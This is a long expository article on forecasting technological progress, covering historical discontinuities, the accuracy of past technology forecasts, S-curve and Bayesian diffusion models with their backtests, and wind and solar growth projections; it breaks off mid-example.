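Nuclear weapons leapt ahead mainly because they used a new source of energy, while earlier explosives released chemical energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that materials store about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy for the same mass, with almost nothing in between, so engineers could not progress gradually from one to the other. Money also mattered. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one, so there was no long period of small, cheap attempts.

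A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. AI Impacts attributes the jump more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to this threshold, though people often cite the threshold as the reason.

The cost figures show no such leap. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost around $335 million to produce and had the power of 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to about $16,800 per ton. Including the cost of developing the first nine bombs raises that to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, because the figure for TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb. Still, atomic bombs brought no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar in 1945. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons implies a cost of about $400 per ton, so any large drop in cost came later.

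### What the large jumps had in common

Like the bomb, high-temperature superconductors depended on new science. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related material did so above 90 kelvin.

Other jumps came from steady progress that a threshold had hidden. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record ocean liner. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' first airplane could reach 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history*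 that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

The jump in speed from ballistic missiles was even more predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach an extremely high speed early on to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than airplanes could have worked out that the first rocket able to cross an ocean would break the speed record by a wide margin.

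Important technologies don't always produce jumps, at least in the available data. Penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity in the records AI Impacts examined. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time it arrived, but the fastest fall seems to have started slightly before doctors could have used it widely. The previous drug worked about as well in patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.

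Jumps don't always produce important technologies. Including less robust cases, AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features such as ship size, compared with 0.7 in other trends. A single determined customer can pay for an extreme feature even if it isn't very useful. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and its main purpose was to frighten people. The ship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and no one built a larger ship for about 40 years.

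A jump can also mark the start of faster growth. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who has just seen a jump shouldn't assume the old rate will resume.

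### Why the true rate is probably lower

AI Impacts calls its 32% figure a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will leap ahead, because it deliberately looked for jumps. Its researchers collected around 90 suggestions from friends and the public, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

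The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't, and rated 12 of them, or 24% of the list, as "big". If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies have had a large, robust jump.

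This sample is better, but the measurements are weaker. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, Sempere's data table, rates aviation as "big" because the Wright brothers were more capable than any earlier aviator, which is not a measured departure from a trend. Eight of the 50 technologies also appear in AI Impacts' study. Sempere considered seven of them plausible big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found discontinuities in only three. Some entries are whole fields, such as robotics, and a field can contain one jump among dozens of technologies that had none. The rate for individual technologies would then be lower, although Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of both broad and narrow entries.

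Another objection is that a smooth curve can still take most people by surprise. A few specialists may watch a number rise for years while governments and companies ignore it. Counting jumps in the data would then understate how often a technology catches people unprepared.

Both studies imply a rate of roughly 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps, or about a 1% chance per decade. The rate for modern technologies may be higher, since some of AI Impacts' trends include thousands of years of slow progress and most of the jumps it found came after 1800. Even so, a forecast that depends on a particular technology making a century of progress in a single jump within the next ten years needs strong evidence specific to that technology, such as a known threshold or a newly discovered source of energy.

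### Technologies that stayed marginal

Some technologies work well but never spread. Concorde entered service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the time other airliners took. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and only 14 entered airline service.

In 1910, someone comparing airships with airplanes could reasonably have bet on the airship. A German company was carrying passengers on airships that year, when airplanes could barely lift more than a pilot. By the 1930s, airships were crossing the Atlantic on a regular schedule. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people in 1937 and effectively ended the business. Airplanes would probably have taken it over anyway, since they were already more than twice as fast and improving quickly.

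People who argue that a crude new technology will succeed often point to successful ones that also began crudely, such as early mobile phones. This argument suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new technologies eventually take off, and that 80% of those 50 look crude for their first ten years. A historian who studied only the successes would find 40 that began crudely. But if 80% of the 950 failures also look crude for ten years, that adds another 760 technologies. The chance that a crude-looking technology will take off is then 40 in 800, or 5%, the same as for the other technologies.

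The earlier studies of mature technologies and household products can help a forecaster estimate how quickly a technology will spread if it succeeds, but not whether it will succeed. Estimating that requires a list of technologies that someone wrote before the outcomes were known.

### Lists of predicted technologies

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a military strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a complete failure. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the panel judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers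 in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their main list of 100. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them very overconfident. Their wording leaves some doubt, but they gave odds as high as five to one in favour to possibilities on a separate list of 25 "less likely" ones, so they must have considered the main 100 more likely than that.

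Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) divides the list into nine fields. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the others, which included transport, health, materials and aerospace. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising. The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who extended the trends of the 1960s would have expected too much progress in almost everything except electronics. He also notes that some of the predicted technologies, such as automated department stores, were feasible but unwanted.

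George Wise found similar variation in an earlier collection of forecasts. The share he judged correct in 1976 ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in the best of 18 technological areas, according to the textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

A later evaluation was more favourable. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources written around the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

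These scores measure whether a technology existed, not how widely it was used. A prediction counted as true if any developed country had a fully tested system, even if no army had bought it. Concorde would have met that standard. Kott and Perconti also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

Predicting when something will happen is harder. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait, so a prediction made 20 years ahead could be off by at most six years. By that standard, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead were.

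Estimates of a forecaster's accuracy can also depend on who checks the predictions. Supporters of the futurist Ray Kurzweil have claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct. The writer Dan Luu checked the list behind that claim and put the figure at 7%. Luu blames many of the errors on Kurzweil's habit of extending exponential trends without asking what was causing them. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

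These results are hard to compare because the forecasts differed in difficulty. A cautious forecaster can score well by predicting only what is nearly certain. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that most old forecasts are vague and give no probabilities, and that there is usually no simple alternative forecast to compare them with. The Kahn and Wiener result is still a useful warning, because more than half of the technologies that two leading futurists considered very likely had not arrived 33 years later.

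### What a crude prototype is worth

A working prototype shows that the basic idea is possible, which rules out one common kind of failure. In 1967, businesses were already using computers, but nobody had put a person into hibernation. A prototype doesn't show whether the technology will become cheap enough, whether many people will want it, or how fast competing technologies will improve.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 technologies take off. Suppose that all 50 had a working prototype early on, and so did 400 of the 950 failures. Seeing a prototype then raises the chance of takeoff from 5% to 11%. Now suppose that costs fell steadily over the next ten years for 35 of those 50 successes but only 40 of those 400 failures. A technology with both a prototype and falling costs then has a 35 in 75 chance of taking off, or about 47%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a sign of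 success is informative only if it is much more common among successes than failures, which is why a record of improvement can be more useful than a prototype.

A prototype's crudeness matters less than whether it already does something useful that nothing else can. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. But a short message had previously taken more than a week to cross the ocean, and the cable's speed advantage justified another attempt. The *Great Eastern* was a far more impressive machine, but it lost money for years as a passenger ship. Its owners sold it, and in 1866 it laid the second cable.

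## Fitting an S-curve to early data

Once a technology has begun to spread, a forecaster can fit an S-curve to the data so far and extend it. The forecaster first chooses a data series, a formula for the curve and a model of the random noise around it. The forecaster then estimates the curve's parameters (the numbers that define it), uses them to project a range of possible futures, and backtests the method on older technologies. The ceiling is the hardest parameter to estimate, because early data contain very little information about it.

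### Choosing the series and the curve

The series should measure the same thing throughout, usually the stock in use. A forecaster who has only annual sales can add them up, but the early totals will be too low if sales began before the records did. A known ceiling, such as 100% of households, makes fitting easier because it removes one parameter, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out. Assuming a 100% ceiling helps only if there is good reason to expect everyone to adopt. Hybrid corn, for example, levelled off at 65% of the acreage in North Dakota.

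The choice of data series can also change the shape of the curve. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, finds that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when the data include how intensively people use them.

The Bertalanffy-Richards curve allows for other shapes by adding one constant, b, to the logistic equation:

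dY/dt = kY[1 − (Y/L)^b]

Y, L and k mean the same as in the logistic, which is the case b = 1. A smaller b makes growth slow down earlier, because (Y/L)^b is then larger at every level below the ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest when Y reaches this fraction of the ceiling:

(1 + b)^(−1/b)

That is 50% for the logistic and about 46% when b is 2/3. If b shrinks towards zero while k grows in proportion to 1/b, the equation approaches the Gompertz curve, which dates from 1825:

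dY/dt = kY ln(L/Y)

A Gompertz curve grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling. Unlike the other two, it has no period of nearly exponential growth, because its percentage growth rate falls from the start. The table shows how much of the growth rate at 1% of the ceiling remains at later stages.

| Curve | Growth rate left at 5% of ceiling | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (b = 1) | 96% | 76% | 51% |
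| Bertalanffy-Richards (b = 2/3) | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| Gompertz | 65% | 30% | 15% |

Combining data from different technologies can lead a forecaster to choose the wrong curve. Wagenvoort simulated 120 technologies that all followed Bertalanffy-Richards curves but started at different times and grew at different rates. Their pooled growth looked like a Gompertz curve, although no individual technology followed one.

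### The noise model

Real figures scatter around any curve, and the forecaster has to decide how large the scatter should be at each stage. One option is a fixed number of units, so that an error of 100 is as likely when the total is 1,000 as when it is 10,000. Another is to add the noise to the logarithm of the odds of adoption:

ln[Y/(L − Y)] = k(t − t₀) + σε

Here t₀ is the date of the inflection point, ε is a random number from a standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. If σ is 0.1, a typical shock changes adoption by about 10% in the early years and by much less near the ceiling.

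Without noise, the log odds of a logistic curve form a straight line with slope k. A forecaster can therefore try many ceilings, fit a straight line to the log odds for each one by least squares, and keep the ceiling with the smallest errors. Griliches used graph paper to do much the same for hybrid corn, but he had data from most of the curve.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Suppose adoption of a technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate k of 0.30, and has now reached 5. A second logistic curve, with a ceiling of 40 and a k of 0.308, passes through the same values today and ten years ago.

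| Years from now | Adoption if the ceiling is 100 | Adoption if the ceiling is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 95.5 | 39.4 |

Over the past ten years the two curves never differ by more than 3%, so noise of 10% would hide the gap. But twenty years from now, one is more than twice as high as the other. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a k of 0.296 fits the same past about as well and reaches 650 in twenty years.

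Each year's growth is evidence about k. The ceiling L affects growth only through the factor 1 − Y/L, which lowers the growth rate only from 0.30 to 0.285 when Y is 5% of L.

Wagenvoort used simulations to measure the resulting errors. Each simulated technology followed a logistic curve with a known ceiling, a k of 0.3 and a σ of 0.1. Wagenvoort took 50 yearly observations ending at a given stage, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 10,000 times for each stage. When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The inflection point was ten years away, but the median estimate was seven. The median estimate of k, however, was within 1% of the true value.

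A forecast based on the median estimates stayed close to the true path until adoption reached about 20% of the ceiling, then fell behind. The estimates remained biased until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Doubling the number of observations at the same stage made the estimates less scattered but did not reveal the ceiling, which forecasters cannot identify until growth visibly slows.

These estimates came from fitting the log odds, which suited the noise in the simulated data. Another common method fits the curve to the raw numbers by least squares, so the last and largest figures have most of the influence. At the same stage, this method's median estimate of the ceiling was 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. A few enormous estimates made the average forecast far too high, although the median forecast was too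 low.

Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. But the size of the bias depends on the noise. When the noise was proportional to the level of adoption and σ was 0.1, the estimates were almost unbiased even at early stages. Wagenvoort had to raise σ to 0.25 to produce a similar underestimate. With only 20 observations and a σ of 0.5, the median estimate of the ceiling was too high.

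### Correcting the bias

Wagenvoort's correction uses simulation to estimate the likely error in the fitted ceiling. The forecaster first fits the curve in the usual way, which gives a ceiling that is probably too low but a growth rate and noise level that are roughly right. The forecaster then simulates many series with that growth rate and noise level, cuts them off at different stages, and fits each one in the same way. Because the forecaster chose the true ceiling of the simulated series, the average ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one is easy to calculate at each stage.

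The forecaster then uses how far ahead the original fit places the inflection point to estimate which stage the real technology has reached. This is the stage at which the artificial series give the same gap on average. The forecaster divides the fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage. If the fitted ceiling is 40 and the ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 100. A final straight-line fit, with the ceiling held at 100, gives new values for k and t₀.

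In 1,000 simulated series that ended at 5% of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1.0 times the true value. The middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value.

The correction fails when the forecaster can't estimate the growth rate and noise well. After Wagenvoort doubled σ to 0.2, the corrected median was still only 0.3 to 0.8 times the true value for series that ended between 1% and 5% of the ceiling. The method also works only if the noise scales with the ceiling, as noise in the log odds does. If the noise is a fixed number of units, the forecaster would have to know the true ceiling to simulate it correctly. The correction also assumes the technology will keep following an S-curve, so it can't account for a sudden change in policy.

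Real data can be much noisier than these simulations. Wagenvoort applied the method to electric cars' share of new sales, using 15 yearly figures with an estimated σ of about 0.4. The corrected curve rises from about 20% in 2024 to about 70% in 2030. Wagenvoort presents this as a demonstration of the method, which is sensible because the figures are few and noisy.

### Borrowing from older technologies

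A forecaster can also fill in the missing information with the histories of other technologies. Wagenvoort, Lafond, Dyer and Farmer developed this approach in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, published in August 2026. They collected 1,362 series and kept 120. They dropped 404 that were too short, 290 that had not reached 80% of their estimated ceiling, 211 with too little early data, and 302 that duplicated a technology already in the set, such as mobile phones in a different country.

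The team used the complete histories to set two constants for all 120 technologies. They set b to 2/3 and the other constant, which controls how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, to 0.8. That leaves four parameters to estimate for each technology: its ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise level. After the team rescaled the histories to the same ceiling, starting growth rate and timing, this curve explained 93% of the variation.

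The evidence that every technology has the same b is less convincing. Separate estimates for each technology varied enormously, with a median of 1.28. But when the team simulated 120 technologies that all had a b of 2/3, the separate estimates were also widely scattered, so much of the variation could be estimation error. Simulations with a b of 1.28 matched the full spread of estimates better, but simulations with 2/3 matched better once the team excluded extreme values. The exact value matters little, since anything between about 0.5 and 1 gave reasonable forecasts. Giving each technology its own b made the forecast ranges less reliable.

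The forecasts use Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and updates it using the data:

probability of parameters given data ∝ probability of data given parameters × prior probability of parameters

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The team used the same broad prior for the ceiling in every case. This prior expresses the ceiling as a multiple of current adoption and peaks at a multiple of 36, with a long tail above that.

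In the example above, ceilings of 40, 100 and 1,000 fitted the past about equally well. An ordinary fit uses only one of them, while a Bayesian forecast uses all three, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. The team's program draws 10,000 sets of parameters in proportion to their updated probabilities and simulates one future from each, including random shocks. The median of these futures is the point forecast, and the middle 90% is the 90% prediction interval. If growth is still close to exponential, many ceilings remain plausible and the interval is very wide. The study's 90% interval for solar power in 2050, for example, spans a factor of 16.

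### How accurate the forecasts were

For the backtest, the team forecast each technology's later growth using only the data up to the point when it had reached 5% of its eventual ceiling. They could identify that point only in hindsight, but the forecasting method did not use this knowledge. Sixty-eight technologies had enough early data for the test.

The team reports that the forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual figures, even decades ahead. The detailed results in Wagenvoort's thesis are somewhat worse. The table shows the median error as a factor, so 2.5 means the forecast was 2.5 times too high or too low.

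| Actual adoption on the date forecast (% of ceiling) | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

When the thesis groups the same forecasts by years ahead instead, the typical error is a factor of about 2 to 2.5 for most horizons up to 30 years. Even with exactly the right parameters, random shocks would cause a typical error of about 28% at the 5% stage.

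Forecasts improve as more of the curve becomes visible. The typical error of the Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts, averaged over the rest of the curve, fell from a factor of 2.5 at the 5% stage to 2.1 at 10%, 1.8 at 25% and 1.4 at 50%. The Gompertz curve did better at the last three stages, with errors of 1.9 at 10%, 1.5 at 25% and 1.3 at 50%.

The team still prefers the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, because the Gompertz forecasts were biased downward and gave less reliable ranges. At the 5% stage, the typical Gompertz forecast was only about half the actual figure. The bias is a weaker objection by the 50% stage, when the typical Gompertz forecast was about 13% too high, compared with 35% for the Bertalanffy-Richards curve. Once a technology's growth has visibly begun to slow, a forecaster would do well to try both curves.

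The Bass model did much worse. Its forecasts were far too low and its ranges were unreliable, but the team draws no strong conclusion about it because they gave it the same priors as the other curves without adjusting them.

The prior for the ceiling also affected the results. Forecasts of adoption near the ceiling were more accurate when made at the 5% stage than at the 10% or 25% stage, despite using less data. At the 5% stage, the true ceiling is 20 times current adoption, which is fairly close to the prior's peak of 36. At the 25% stage it is only four times, so the same prior probably pulls the forecast too high. Wagenvoort found that adjusting the prior to a technology's approximate stage made forecasts from the 5% stage considerably more accurate. An analyst can often judge the stage roughly from whether growth has started to slow.

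These tests compare S-curves with one another, but a forecaster also needs to know whether an S-curve beats a simpler method. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compares S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series using its own recent values and errors. Both were used to forecast the number of research papers in different technical fields. They were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's percentage errors were around a hundred times as large. The paper therefore recommends ARIMA. Paper counts measure research activity, not adoption, so the result may not apply to sales or users. It is still a good reason to include a simple method in any backtest.

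### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half fall below the 50th, and so on. The team checked this by finding where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. For forecasts made at the 5% stage, the largest gap between the expected and actual shares of outcomes below a given percentile was about 30 percentage points. Too many outcomes were near or above the top of the forecast range.

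The team corrected this by stretching each distribution around its median, m. A value y above the median becomes:

m(y/m)^w

Below the median, the exponent is the square root of w, so the interval stretches less on the lower side than on the upper. The value of w depends on the technology's estimated stage and is about 1.9 at 5% of the ceiling, 3.6 at 25% and 1.7 at 50%. If the median forecast at the 5% stage is 100 and the original interval runs from 50 to 300, the new interval runs from about 38 to 830.

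This reduced the largest gap from 30 percentage points to 14, so the forecasts are better calibrated but still imperfect. The team also left out each technology in turn, chose w from the others, and tested it on the one left out. The results barely changed, so the improvement doesn't depend on a few unusual cases.

The intervals needed almost no widening for simulated technologies that followed the model exactly, so the original intervals were too narrow mainly because real technologies depart from the model. For example, in Wagenvoort's first set of simulations, the growth rate k could be estimated almost exactly from early data. For the real technologies, the typical estimate of k at the 5% stage was about 25% lower than the value from the full history. Early data are still a better guide to the growth rate than to the ceiling.

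### What the forecasts leave out

The method uses only a technology's past adoption, so it cannot account for new policies, accidents or competitors. Jakhmola and colleagues question whether technologies that depend heavily on policy, such as wind and solar power, follow the standard S-curve at all. Forecast errors can be large. When fitted to nuclear power data up to 1974, the model gave a median forecast for 2024 of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The actual figure was still within the 95% interval, but near the bottom. A forecast made from data up to 1984, after the Three Mile Island accident had slowed the industry, was much closer.

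The ceiling can also move. In 30-year backtests for natural gas and hydropower, actual output rose above even the widened intervals. World energy demand had been growing by about 2% a year, so both sources kept growing although their shares of the total changed little. Letting the ceiling rise by 2% a year largely fixed these two forecasts. But that rate came from the historical record, and other energy sources grew more slowly. Useful energy from oil, for example, grew by only about 1.3% a year between 1983 and 2022.

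The backtests also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team chose b, the carry-over of shocks and the amount of widening using the same 120 technologies. The effect is probably small, since these choices apply to all the technologies and don't fit any single one closely. Repeating the analysis with a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results.

A more serious problem is that the main set includes only technologies that matured. Tankwa warns that careless use of S-curves can turn uncertain and politically contested processes into "stories of inevitability". A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of a stall separately. Suppose a 90% interval is well calibrated for technologies that mature, but the technology being forecast has a 30% chance of stalling below the interval. The chance that the interval contains the outcome is then 0.7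 × 0.9, or 63%.

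## Wind and solar power as a test of S-curve forecasts

Wind and solar power allow an unusually thorough test of forecasting methods. Researchers have yearly output figures for more than 200 countries, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has published projections for decades. In 2026, two research groups published forecasts that differ widely, and the next few years of data should help show which is more accurate.

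### Official projections and what happened

For about two decades, the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed far less solar power than the world went on to build.

| Outlook published | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW added in 2015 |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW in total by 2023 |
| 2017–2018 | around 100 GW added a year for two decades | 593 GW added in 2024 |
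| 2022 (net-zero scenario) | additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 664 GW added in 2025 |

The figures for 2015 additions come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (Unearthed, 2017), an article from Greenpeace's newsroom. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) makes the comparison with the 2015 outlook and reports that the 2024 outlook had more than 16,000 gigawatts in 2050, over 11 times the 2015 figure. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and describe the net-zero scenario in a column for pv magazine. They found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so the large error was specific to renewables.

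Each outlook started from the latest actual figure and held annual additions roughly constant. That constant level was about 50 gigawatts a year in early 2016, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), and about 100 two years later. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, suggests that the agency treated policy as the main driver of growth, so constant policies meant constant additions. But steady additions still raise cumulative production, and each doubling of cumulative production has historically cut the cost of solar panels by 20 to 25%. Adding 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years to an initial 500 would amount to 2.3 doublings and cut the cost by 40 to 49%. Koomey saw no reason why panels that much cheaper would not sell faster.

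The IEA says these figures were never predictions. Its 2024 outlook states that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast" and that they exist to inform decision-makers about their options. This is a fair defence of the 2015 outlook, which came out before the Paris climate agreement, but a weaker one of the flat additions, because solar could keep getting cheaper without any change in policy.

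The agency also publishes forecasts, and those were too low as well. Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in May 2021, after only six months. Commercial forecasts were also too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that solar installations would peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024. The industry installed almost five times that in 2024.

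More recent forecasts have been too high, as BloombergNEF's repeated cuts to its 2026 estimate show. In 2024 the IEA expected annual additions of all renewables to rise every year and reach almost 940 gigawatts in 2030 (IEA, *Global renewables growth set to outpace current government goals for 2030*). Its November 2026 forecast is for almost 4,800 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 (WAM, *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies*, 2026). That averages about 800 gigawatts a year, the same as the record set in 2025. Solar makes up about 3,600 gigawatts of the total (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026), or 600 a year, which is also about equal to the agency's count for the latest year. Past underestimates of solar are not enough reason to assume that this forecast is too low.

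### Solar as an almost exponential curve

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* also applies the Bayesian method of Wagenvoort's team to the world totals for solar and wind. Its median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290 PWh. A petawatt-hour is 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), and the world generated 32.4 PWh of electricity in 2025, according to *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The 90% interval for wind is much narrower, at 4 to 17 PWh.

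Solar's interval is so wide because its growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, which gives little information about the ceiling. Solar supplied about 1.9 PWh of useful energy in 2024. Reaching 18 PWh by 2050 would require average growth of 9% a year, while 85 PWh would require 16% and 290 PWh would require 21%. Growth has recently been around 30% a year, which doubles output every 2.6 years, so if the slowdown starts five years later than expected, the eventual total could be almost four times as high.

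The low end of the interval is the outcome if solar growth starts to slow almost immediately. The data limit the high end less firmly, because near-exponential growth could continue for an unknown number of years. Wind growth has already begun to slow, which provides some evidence about its ceiling. In his thesis, Wagenvoort gave an even wider 2050 interval for solar and estimated that solar had reached 0.3 to 14% of its ceiling and wind 12 to 63%.

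The upper end for solar is hard to take literally because it is nine times the electricity the world generated in 2025, and a method that uses only past output can't account for whether anyone would want that much. The lower end is more informative. Solar output rose by 600 TWh in 2025 to almost 2,700 TWh, according to Τα Νέα's *Ηλιακή ενέργεια* (2026). If it kept rising by 600 TWh a year, it would reach about 18 PWh in 2050, so the method gives only about a 5% chance that growth will be slower than that.

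### National growth in pulses

Jakhmola and colleagues (*Joule*, June 2026) reject the assumption that wind and solar follow an S-curve. They studied each technology's share of electricity in individual countries and found that, after an erratic formative phase, growth takes off and accelerates briefly until the technology supplies about 3% of the country's electricity. The share then rises fairly steadily, by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is slower than the first peak in growth. For the middle half of countries, the rate is between 0.3 and 1.9 points a year for solar and between 0.4 and 1.5 for wind. At 0.7 points a year, going from 3% to 30% takes almost 39 years.

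This steady pace is an average over bursts of faster growth separated by slowdowns. *Re-accelerating wind power in Europe* (Vetier and Vinichenko, 2026) found that onshore wind departed strongly from an S-curve in 16 of the 18 largest EU countries. The first acceleration typically ended when onshore wind supplied 4% of electricity, as governments withdrew or weakened their support. Growth picked up again in 13 countries, often after support returned. Later peaks in growth were about as high as the first, and growth after the first peak averaged about a quarter below it. A slowdown could therefore be due to a loss of government support rather than an approaching ceiling.

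In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, the same team, turned these findings into a forecasting model called PROLONG. They simulated 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries each, in which growth starts at different times and sometimes comes in two pulses. They then trained a machine-learning program to infer the global outcome from incomplete national records. In one backtest, they used data up to 2015 to forecast wind and solar power's shares of world electricity in 2023.

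| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| PROLONG (median) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Exponential | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic | 5% | 1.5% |
| Actual share in 2023 | 7% | 5.3% |

PROLONG was clearly the best of the three and also did better in tests on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. But the team tried several versions of the model and kept the one that performed best for each technology, which makes the backtest slightly too favourable. The comparison doesn't include Wagenvoort's Bayesian method, which is meant to avoid the low ceilings of a plain logistic fit.

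In the *Joule* paper, the team reports that its measures of national growth phases also outperformed year-on-year trends and fitted S-curve parameters. It adds that peak growth in the leading countries is a reliable upper bound on global growth. If countries' shares of world electricity use stay constant, the global growth rate in percentage points is a weighted average of the national rates, so it can't exceed the fastest of them. The bound therefore holds unless later adopters grow faster than the leaders did. According to Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the team found in an earlier study that later adopters don't grow faster. Still, growth in China and Australia was faster after the first pulse than during it, so a bound based on early peaks could be too low.

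### How countries add up to a smooth curve

Global growth can follow a smooth curve even when growth in individual countries follows a very different pattern. In a hypothetical group of ten countries that use equal amounts of electricity, solar takes off in years 0, 4, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 21. In each country, solar's share of electricity then rises by one percentage point a year for 20 years and stops rising.

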